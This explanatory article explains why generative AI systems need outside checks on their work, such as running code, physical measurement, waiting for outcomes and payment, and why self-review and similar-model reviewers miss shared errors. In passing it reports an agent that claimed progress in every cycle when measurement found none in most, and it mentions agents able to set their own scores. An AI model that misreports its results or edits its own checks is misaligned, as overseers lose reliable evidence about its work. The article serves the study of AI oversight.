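# Checks a generative AI system cannot supply for itself: running code, physical measurement, the passage of time and payment

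## What is an outside check on a system's own work?

An outside check on a generative AI system's work is an observation whose result the system does not write. For example, someone runs the program, measures the device, waits to see whether the forecast comes true, or puts the product on sale and counts the buyers. Generative systems now write programs, circuit designs and forecasts in large quantities, and they can just as easily write a review of each one and a report that it works. Because the same system writes the work, the review and the report, a mistake in the work can carry over into the other two.

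### The basic terms

A generative system is an AI model, or an agent built on a model, that produces text, code, designs or predictions. An agent is a program that lets the model use tools, for example to open files, run commands or send an order to a supplier, and feeds the results into the model's next step. Official definitions tend to cover only the models. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *generative artificial intelligence* as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce "derived synthetic content" such as images, audio and text.

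The work is whatever the system delivers for use, such as a program, a board layout or a prediction, but not the system's comments on it. A specification is the written statement of what the work should do, and a check compares the work against it. Metrology, the science of measurement, established this idea long ago. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, gives examples of clear requirements. A sample of industrial waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. A grocery scale with a standard one-kilogram weight on it must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams. The guide divides a test of conformity into measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement and deciding what to do next. A requirement such as "make the scale accurate" can't be used in the comparison, because it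 doesn't specify which readings would fail.

An outside check is an observation whose result is determined by something other than the system's own output, even if the system requested the observation. Self-review is any judgement of the work by the system that produced it or by a copy of that system. It includes rereading the work and opening a fresh session with instructions to act as a hostile critic, since the same model is still judging the work.

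Outside checks and self-review often happen within the same minute. An agent runs its tests, which is an outside check, then reads the output and decides that the job is done, which is self-review. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, lists tests, compilers, program outputs and observations of the machine as signals these agents can use. The researchers ran each task's official evaluator on the machine's state when the agent had a complete solution, then compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

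Standards bodies use "verification" for something broader than an outside check. JCGM's *2.44 verification*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines it as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". Electropedia's *verification* entry, from an online dictionary of electrical engineering terms, allows that evidence to come from alternative calculations or a review of documents. A generative system can do both unaided, so a design could count as verified in the standard sense without any outside check. An opinion from a human colleague or an unrelated model is not self-review, but it is still a judgement based on reading the work rather than observing what it does.

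A false pass is bad work that a check accepts, and a false fail is good work that a check rejects. Suppose a thermometer may err by at most half a degree, and the laboratory's reference instrument reads 0.2 degrees too high. A thermometer that reads 0.6 degrees too high will appear to be 0.4 degrees out and pass, while one that reads 0.4 degrees too low will appear to be 0.6 degrees out and fail. OIML calls the chances of these two errors consumer's risk and producer's risk. A laboratory that narrows the range of readings it accepts will get fewer false passes but more false fails. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each error.

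A check's false-pass rate can mean the share of bad designs that it accepts or the share of accepted designs that are bad, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a check accepts 10% of bad designs and 95% of good ones. If 20 out of 100 designs are bad, it accepts 2 bad designs and 76 good ones, so under 3% of the designs it accepts are bad. If 80 out of 100 are bad, the same check accepts 8 bad designs and 19 good ones, so about 30% of the designs it accepts are bad.

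All of this is relative to the specification, which may set the wrong requirements. The JCGM entry notes that "not every verification is a validation". For example, a thermometer accurate to half a degree can meet its specification and still be useless to a buyer who needs accuracy to a tenth.

### Starting an observation and determining it

An agent with the right tools can run a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can execute. It can order an assay, a laboratory test of how much of a substance a sample contains or how active that substance is. It can also offer goods for sale in an online shop. The agent chooses when and how to do each of these, and how many times to try, but it does not choose the result.

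In one sense, a system that writes a program determines what the compiler returns, because the result depends on the program. To see whether the system determines the result in any other way, one can hold the work and the procedure constant and vary only what else the system writes, such as its summary, its stated confidence and its prediction of the result. If the observation is the same under every variation, the system started the observation but did not otherwise determine it. For example, a program with a missing bracket fails to compile however confident the agent's summary is.

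A scoring program can look like an outside check but fail this test if the agent has permission to edit the file where the program stores its results, because the agent can then set its own score. Park and Choi (2026) guarded against this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, which reports an experiment on agents that work unattended through repeated cycles of changes. A program that simulated users measured the effect of each change. The researchers isolated that program from the agent, including over the network, and confirmed at every run that the agent could not reach it. No real people took part, so the measurement was outside the agent only because of this isolation.

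A barrier does not stop the agent from choosing an easy question. *Agentic Verification*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), describes tests that replace real components with stand-ins. Such a test can pass while the feature fails for users, because the agent and the test "share a misunderstanding". Running the test is still an outside check by the definition above, since the machine determined the result. But the result only shows whether the code passes that test, which may be a poor substitute for checking whether it meets the specification.

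### The observation and the sentence about it

Because a generative system produces sentences, it can write "All 214 tests passed" after running all 214 tests, only twelve, or none, and a reader can't tell which from the wording. The observation is the event in the machine, in which the tests ran and returned particular values.

Park and Choi build their argument on this difference. Some agent products use a second model to judge, turn by turn, whether the agent has reached its goal, and that judge generally has access only to the conversation. If the agent writes "the metrics improved", the judge can assess whether the claim is plausible and fits the rest of the transcript, but it cannot check the metrics. In the experiment, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, while the separate measurement found no gain, or a loss, in 56% of them. Because the agent claimed an improvement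 every time, its claims could not help identify the cycles that went well. This was a pilot, so the 56% should not be generalized to other agents and tasks, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

The same experiment shows a limit to the argument. Reading the finished file is enough when it contains everything needed to judge success. Park and Choi added a task of this kind, and the judge's false acceptances on it fell to zero.

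Metrologists also distinguish an observation from the thing observed. The OIML guide gives the example of a steel block whose length nobody can observe directly. Instead, a person closes a micrometer on the two ends of the block, reads the display and infers the length, allowing for thermal expansion and the instrument's calibration. The true length, the number on the display and the number in the written report can therefore all differ. An error in the display is a fault in the check, while an error that first appears in the report arose somewhere between the instrument and the reader.

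### Four kinds of outside check

Running code is the most familiar kind of outside check. A spreadsheet formula that divides by an empty cell produces an error message regardless of what the formula was meant to do. Other examples are running a test suite or a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line.

Physical measurement uses an instrument to check an object. A cook who thinks a bowl holds 500 grams of flour can check by weighing the flour on kitchen scales.

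The passage of time settles predictions. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. No instrument can measure on Monday whether it will rain the next day, but by Tuesday night it has either rained or not.

Payment is an outside check because another person gives up the money. Friends may praise home-made jam out of kindness. The maker can invite a stranger at a market stall to buy a jar, but can't make that purchase on the stranger's behalf.

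Something different determines the result of each check: the machine that runs the code, the material being measured, later events, or another person's choice whether to pay.

### An invented example: the temperature sensor

In an invented case, a small company asks an agent to design a battery-powered temperature sensor for greenhouses. The agent selects the parts, lays out the circuit board and writes the sensor's software. It then delivers the files and reports that the design meets its four-line specification.

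| Specification | Outside check | What fixes the result |
|---|---|---|
| The software stores a reading every ten minutes and resumes after a power cut | Run the software | The processor that executes it |
| Readings stay within 0.5 °C of the true temperature from −10 to 40 °C | Build the board and compare it with a reference thermometer | The parts, the solder and the heat |
| One coin cell lasts two years | Leave the sensor running and wait | The cell and two years of use |
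| At $30 each, 500 units sell in six months | Offer the sensor for sale | The buyers |

The agent's report supports the third line with arithmetic. The cell holds 220 milliampere-hours and the board draws 10 microamperes on average, so dividing the first by the second gives 22,000 hours, or about two and a half years. The division is correct, but it does not show that the finished board draws 10 microamperes, or that the cell delivers its rated charge through two winters in a greenhouse.

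In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a written specification for a satellite-navigation antenna with a built-in amplifier. In about two hours, the agent used scripts to run professional simulators and produced a complete board design with its manufacturing files. The design met every requirement in simulation. For instance, the antenna's gain, a measure of how strongly it favours one direction, was 5.15 dBic against a required 3. The prototype had not yet been fabricated or measured. Heinrichs and colleagues conclude that verifying through measurements is "inherently beyond the scope of an LLM agent". That is true of the physical measurement itself, but less obviously true of arranging it, since an agent could order the board and book the laboratory.

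Other teams have built what the system designed. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) covers three devices, a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, whose prototypes worked without any circuit fixes. Little more than a year earlier, the models the company tried could not reliably lay out a board. Results are still uneven. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, on a benchmark of electrical engineering tasks, and adds that most boards need stringent testing and validation by several independent engineers before a production run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DS2Agent*, found that design agents with no access to real hardware get details wrong. Their own agents, built from component datasheets, can therefore connect to the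 physical component and correct their information about it.

### More work than people can read

For most of the history of software, the usual safeguard was a colleague who read the code. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that this worked because reviewers could keep up with authors, since no developer could write ten thousand meaningful lines in a day. Seb Murray, writing for MIT Sloan, observes that AI systems now produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway.

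*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports how code review changed at one software company, using records on 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the volume of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not reverse more of the changes afterwards, which is some reassurance, though reversals are a coarse measure of quality.

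Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, generalise the problem in an economic model in which the human capacity to verify has replaced the capacity to produce as the scarce resource. They warn against using AI to verify AI because the producer and the checker may have the same blind spots. Osmani sees the same bottleneck in software but is more hopeful. He would have agents run many more checks on their own code and have people review the evidence instead of every line.

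## Why can some observations not be worked out from the inside?

Even a system that reasons well cannot always predict what an outside check would show, so it still needs the checks. The obstacle is different for each kind of check, and more computing power removes only the obstacle to predicting what code will do.

A program's code and input determine its output. The agent that wrote the greenhouse sensor's software has the code, and it can choose an input, such as a power cut during the third reading. If the processor behaves as its manual describes, the agent has all the information it needs to work out whether the software resumes. But this may take millions of steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

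The sensor's accuracy depends on facts that are missing from the agent's files. A datasheet may give a part's maximum error as 0.3 °C, but no one can work out from it the actual error of the part on this particular board. Someone with a reference thermometer can measure that error the same day.

An instrument can measure the coin cell's charge today, but whether the cell will last two years is not yet a fact, because the two winters it has to last through have not happened.

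A sale depends on somebody else's decision. A buyer may read the description, compare the sensor with a rival product and change her mind over the price, so unlike a coin cell, she can respond to what the agent does. Even if the agent correctly predicts that she will pay, the company doesn't have her $30 until she pays it.

### How much a fixed stock of data can support

In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) express mathematically the idea that more work on the same data can't supply a missing fact. They want to explain why training on machine-generated data sometimes improves models and sometimes makes them worse. The argument also applies to reviews and reports, since a system produces these from what it already has.

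X is the truth that the system is supposed to get right, D is the data it has, and Z is the model trained on D. The mutual information I(X;D) is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if D has no bearing on X.

Now assume that training uses D, some random choices made inside the computer, and nothing else. Any connection between the model and the truth must then run through the data, which gives a chain:

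X → D → Z

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, applies to every chain of this form:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The model can't carry more information about the truth than the data did. To prove this, count the information that D and Z together carry about X. One can start with D and add what Z contributes, or start with Z and add what D contributes, and the total is the same:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

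The vertical bar means "given". I(X;Z|D) is zero, because someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from a model made from D. I(X;D|Z) can't be negative. So I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D). Random sampling doesn't raise this limit. It produces more varied candidates, but the randomness is unrelated to X, so it can't help pick the right one.

Suppose training also uses an outside signal S, such as the results of running each candidate program. The model now depends on D and S together, and the limit becomes:

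I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The extra term is the information S adds about the truth for someone who already has the data. Li and colleagues count a signal as external if it affects which outputs the training process keeps and the model's current outputs alone do not determine it. This is looser than the definition of an outside check, because it allows a second model that judges the work and never changes. It does not settle whether such a fixed judge is enough.

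An invented example shows the size of the extra term. Suppose the agent's files make it 80% likely that the finished sensor board draws 10 microamperes and 20% likely that a fault raises this to 40. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A second report written from the same files contributes nothing towards resolving it. A reading from a perfect ammeter contributes all 0.72 bits, and a reading from an ammeter that shows the wrong one of the two values a tenth of the time contributes 0.36 bits on average.

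Both inequalities set upper limits, and a system may perform well below them. A first draft may use only a little of what the data support, in which case a second reading can find real mistakes. Self-review can therefore still be useful, but only experiments can show how much it catches. An outside signal, such as an ammeter reading, doesn't guarantee improvement either, because the system may ignore it.

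### A judge retrained on its own verdicts

The same reasoning applies when a model generates data, trains on them and repeats the cycle. If nothing from outside enters, each new model Z(t+1) is made only from the previous model Z(t), so it cannot contain more information about X: I(X;Z(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z(t)). In practice, Li and colleagues expect the model to lose some information in each round, because finite samples leave out rare cases and training is never exact.

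The researchers saw a loop of this kind go wrong while training a judge, a model that decides whether another model's replies meet a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a given format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no list of correct ones to compare against. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, starting each round in a fresh context. The share of replies it accepted fell every round, until it rejected nearly everything. The replies stayed the same, so only the judge had changed. Its criticisms looked plausible at each step, so someone who read only these would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

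Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they present this as the decline that their inequality predicts. The inequality limits how much the judge's verdicts can reflect the real requirements, but it doesn't give the direction of the drift, so it would fit equally well with a judge that came to accept everything. They also report the episode briefly, without acceptance rates for each round. Still, the episode shows that a judge's standards can move a long way without an outside check, even when the judge starts with a fresh context.

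### What running a known program adds

The information argument does not explain why programmers constantly learn things by running programs whose text is in front of them. Li and colleagues list verifiers that run programs among their external signals. But if D already contains the program, its input and the full definition of the programming language, these determine the output. S is then a function of D, so the extra term I(X;S|D) is zero and, by this measure, running the program adds no information.

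*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to an assumption in the theory. Claude Shannon's measure of information, on which the data processing inequality rests, ignores the effort needed to work something out. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the data at once. The paper replaces that observer with one who has limited time.

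Their definition starts from a problem of compression. The observer has to describe some data Y using a probability model P, which is itself a program and must run within a time limit T. The total cost in bits is:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y)]

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average number of extra bits needed to spell out the data given the model. The chosen model has the lowest total among those that run within the time limit. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can learn from them. Its second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to the observer. A long run of alternating zeros and ones scores low on both, while a long run of coin flips has almost no epiplexity and high entropy.

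Unlike Shannon's quantities, these can grow when a computer only follows fixed instructions. For example, a cryptographic generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, a standard definition of practical computation, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

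In that example the observer lacks the seed. An experiment with cellular automata is closer to running a known program on a known input. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on the current values of the cell and its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries defines the rule. Under the rule numbered 30, the row 0001000 becomes 0011100 and then 0110010. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

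The rule and the first row leave nothing uncertain in Shannon's sense, but the three rules tested gave very different results. The models quickly mastered rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output remained as unpredictable to them as noise. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they were given more computing power, and this rule had by far the highest epiplexity. The models had to infer each rule from examples, which adds to the difficulty. But all three rules are tables with eight entries, so their length can't explain the difference in difficulty.

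Anyone who knows rule 30 can get the answer with 3,072 table lookups, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. A generative system could try to write out the same lookups in its reasoning, but if it got each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 3,072 right only about 5% of the time. Running the program is therefore useful even to a system that knows exactly how the program works.

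### No general shortcut

Some programs' results can be worked out without running them. For example, a formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to a million, so a loop doesn't have to add them. But an argument that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no method can do this for every program, even when the question is only whether the program ever stops, which computer scientists call the halting problem.

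If a predictor always answered this question correctly, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary runs on its own text, the prediction is about Contrary itself, and Contrary does the opposite. The prediction is therefore wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

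Running a program doesn't solve the halting problem either, since someone who has waited a week for it to stop can't tell whether it would stop on the eighth day. But a small change to the argument gives a case where running the program works and prediction fails. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether a program will print 0 or 1, and Contrary prints the opposite of the digit forecast for it. Contrary finishes shortly after the predictor answers, so anyone who runs it can see which digit it prints and that the forecast was wrong.

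The theorem concerns a method for all programs, so it doesn't show how often a good predictor would fail on the programs people actually write. It also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, which means it is in a loop. In principle, one could therefore always find out whether a program stops by watching for a repeated state. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states.

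### What stays outside for any reasoner

A reasoner that had unlimited time and made no mistakes could work out the output of any program that finishes by stepping through it. It could also check any proof against its axioms and rules, because a proof checker is a program. Running code and checking proofs are therefore outside checks only for limited reasoners, which include every real system and every person.

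The same reasoner would gain much less on the other three checks. If its data leave open whether the board draws 10 microamperes or 40, it can work out exactly how likely each is, but not which is correct. The same holds for next year's weather and a stranger's purchase. Even if the laws of physics fix the future completely, calculating it would require the present state of the world as input, and no forecaster's data contain that. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the same distinction in general terms: the conservation of information limits what a system can reach, and limited resources determine how much of that it does reach.

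How much a check adds depends on both the kind of check and the data. Astronomers can already calculate next year's eclipses to within seconds, so they learn almost nothing new about an eclipse's timing by waiting for it.

A single run of a program can also produce two kinds of observation. The number of steps the program takes follows from its text and input, but the number of seconds also depends on the processor's temperature, the memory layout and what else the machine is doing, so speed on a real machine is a physical measurement. An agent that reasons perfectly about its code can still be wrong about the code's speed, and about any output that depends on a network connection or on a library version the agent hasn't seen.

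None of this requires a person. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from isolation, because a machine could read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to independent verifiers with very little human help. But something other than its current model must be able to prove it wrong.

### The newspaper and the fuel gauge

Wittgenstein (1953) writes in *Philosophical Investigations* that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". He imagines someone who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein says this confirms nothing unless the mental picture can itself be tested, and compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. He is discussing whether a person could give a word a purely private meaning, but the principle applies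 generally.

If a smudge has turned a 3 into an 8 in one copy of the paper, a second copy will reveal it. Similarly, asking a model the same question twice can expose a mistake it makes only occasionally. Neither check reveals an error that was in the original paper or that the model makes every time.

Two of Wittgenstein's other examples fit the remaining checks well. A person who imagines loading tests on the materials for a bridge has only imagined a justification for its dimensions. He also asks, "Why can't my right hand give my left hand money?" The right hand can pass over the coins and write a deed of gift, and the left can write a receipt, but the practical consequences of a gift don't follow. Much the same happens when an agent orders its own greenhouse sensor from an account it controls. The shop records an order and a payment, but no stranger has given anything up.

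In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel added a case about instruments, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out in detail. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, though she has no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that it reads full and concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on many days, she has a long list of correct readings and no errors, from which she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps seems to pass that test even though she has never looked into the tank.

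Other philosophers have discussed this problem as "easy knowledge", and they disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that she is conducting a no-lose investigation. She knows before she starts that she will count whatever the gauge reads as correct, so a gauge stuck at full would have earned the same perfect record. He argues that an investigation can't count in favour of a conclusion if it could never have counted against it. Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places the mistake earlier. In his view, Roxanne had no right to believe that the tank was full on the first day, because nobody may trust an unverified source on any subject, including its own reliability.

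Barnett's rule is hard to apply to every source. If Roxanne checks the tank with a dipstick, she needs a reason to trust the dipstick, then a reason to trust whatever she used to check the dipstick, and eventually she runs out of sources. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory strict enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning is open to scepticism, the conclusion that nobody knows much.

Titelbaum's condition is easier to use for checks on a generative system's work because it doesn't require an instrument whose reliability was established without relying on anything else. The dipstick may be faulty too, but its reading could differ from the gauge's, which would show that at least one of them is wrong. The condition also rules out some weak checks that the definition of an outside check allows. Suppose an agent runs its program, copies the outputs into a test file as the expected results,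 and then runs the tests. If the program gives the same outputs each time, the tests can't fail, so passing them is no evidence that the outputs were right.

### The objection from self-play

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2018, seems to be a counterexample to much of this. As Finzi and colleagues describe it, AlphaZero had the rules of chess and a learning procedure, both simple to state, but no human games. It played against itself until it was stronger than any person. One system chose the moves for both sides and nobody measured anything in the world, yet the result was a large body of knowledge about openings, tactics and strategy.

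But a separate part of the software, not AlphaZero's network, applied the rules and determined who had won. Checkmate was a loss even if the network had rated the losing side's chances highly. Each finished game was therefore an outside check of the same kind as running a program.

The rules of chess also determine who can win from any given position. A reasoner with unlimited time could derive perfect play from them without playing any games, so AlphaZero's games added no information in Shannon's sense. The program gained structure that a limited learner could reach only through computation, which took thousands of hours on specialised chips. Self-play shows how much a system can learn by running code, but it doesn't change the case for the other three checks: physical measurement, the passage of time and payment.

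AlphaZero could learn only what followed from the rules it was given. If a programmer had made a mistake in the rule for castling, AlphaZero would have become superb at a slightly different game. Playing more games would not have exposed the error, though checking a rule book would have. Likewise, an agent that practised in a simulated greenhouse would learn how the simulator behaves, including any ways it differs from a real greenhouse.

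Systems that also judge their own answers do worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, studied a training method called R-Zero. One part of the system writes mathematics problems, another answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. They trained a small language model this way for 15 rounds and tested it after each round on separate problems with known answers. Its accuracy peaked in round 4, levelled off, and began to decline in round 9. The early gains are consistent with the information argument, since a model can start well below its limit.

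Four commonly used internal indicators, such as the variety of the model's outputs, did not clearly show the decline. However, Wang and colleagues devised another internal measure, of how much new material each round's text contained, which reached zero in round 3, just before the peak. This measure can show that the model has little left to learn from its own output, but not which of its answers are wrong.

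R-Zero and AlphaZero differ in their models, tasks and training, so the contrast between them is not a controlled experiment. It is still what one would expect from the difference in how their results are judged. R-Zero trains on its model's majority answer, which changes as the model changes, so a mistake that becomes common enough counts as correct. AlphaZero's training did not change the rules for checkmate.

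## How much does a system's review of its own work catch?

A system may catch most of the flaws in other people's work but few of its own if it tends to overlook the same things it gets wrong.

### Failing on the same cases

In the 1980s the researchers Eckhardt and Lee worked out mathematically why separately written programs tend to fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to a producer and a reviewer. For a task x, b(x) is the probability that the producer's work contains a flaw of some kind, and t(x) is the probability that the reviewer misses such a flaw if it is there. A flaw escapes if the producer makes it and the reviewer misses it. If these two events are independent for any given task, the probability of an escape, averaged over all tasks, is:

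P(escape) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is the average over tasks. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the producer tends to make them.

Suppose 10% of the producer's work is flawed and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the covariance is zero, 2% of the work is flawed and gets through. But some tasks are harder than others, and an invented example shows how much this can matter:

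| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Producer makes a flaw | Reviewer misses a flaw | Escapes, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 60% | 3.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4.0% |

The averages are still 10% and 20%, but twice as many flaws get past the reviewer. This can happen even if the producer and the reviewer are two people who have never met, as long as they find the same tasks hard.

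The coincident-failure ratio compares the actual escapes with the number that independence predicts:

ρ = P(escape) / (P(flaw) × P(miss))

Here P(miss) is the reviewer's miss rate on flaws that did not come from the producer, such as ones an engineer planted. A ratio of 1 means that the producer and reviewer fail independently, and in the table the ratio is 2. If it were 3, 6% of the work would be flawed and pass review. Since 10% of the work is flawed, the reviewer would be missing 60% of the producer's flaws, compared with 20% of other flaws. With these rates the ratio can't exceed 5, where the reviewer misses all of the producer's flaws. It can fall below 1 if the reviewer is best at the tasks where the producer is worst.

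A team can measure the ratio by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the producer's flaws by its miss rate on planted flaws. The main difficulty is planting realistic flaws. If the planted flaws are more obvious than the producer's real mistakes, the ratio will be high even for a reviewer that has nothing in common with the producer.

Ghanem expects a high ratio when one family of models writes software, defends it and attacks it to find weaknesses, because the models share training data and other origins. He says this hypothesis is untested for the three roles together, but there are experiments on simpler arrangements.

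### Tests written after the code

Coding agents often write a program and then its tests, so a mistake in the program can reappear in a test's expected result. Suppose the greenhouse sensor's software wrongly resets its clock to zero after a power cut. An agent that has just read this code may write a test with zero as the expected time, and the bug will make the test pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used five models, mostly small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write ten solutions to each task in three public sets of Python problems. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and selected the hardest fault to expose on each task.

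The models then wrote tests in two settings. In one, the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply. In the other, a fresh session contained only the task description. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written without it. All five models did worse with the faulty code in the conversation.

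When the researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code and told it to question and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789 tests but caught fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. The amount of code the tests ran did not explain the difference. Tests written from the description caught more faults even though, in many cases, they triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the models that had seen the code wrote worse expected results, though they did not examine those results directly.

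Both percentages would probably be higher on ordinary faults, since the researchers removed the easy ones. The comparison isolates the harm from having the code in view. It doesn't give the coincident-failure ratio, because the faults were the same in both settings. An agent can avoid the harm from seeing the code by writing its tests from the specification before it writes the program, but it may still misread the specification in the same way both times.

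### Forty-eight programs from one specification

One way to look for shared errors is to have many producers work separately from the same specification and compare their failures. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson did this in 1986 with 27 student programmers at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

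Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent product, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a 200-case entry test. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if each program had failed independently at its observed rate.

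Most of the shared failures came from one piece of geometry. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

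The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several different agents. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ambiguity in the specification caused some of the other failures.

The researchers also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the fall in the mean came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for over half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

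No group failed on more than 419 inputs, but at least one group in twenty failed on exactly that many, as would be expected if two members shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third. Voting is still useful because any disagreement shows that at least one member is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. However, it can't correct an error that most of the voters share. The study covers a single specification and one program per combination, so its exact rates may not apply to other software.

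### Using a different model as the reviewer

Having a different model review the work helps with shared errors only to the extent that different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, though even unrelated models would agree more often than that, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

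Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what such similarity does to a model's judgement of other models. Their measure corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree often just by both being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. An earlier measure that they build on counts only the agreement beyond this:

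k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, k is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

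Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now old, so their percentages don't describe current models. But the trend is a reason to measure whether newer models make independent errors instead of assuming they do.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the best of the other models, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original model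 reviewing its own work.

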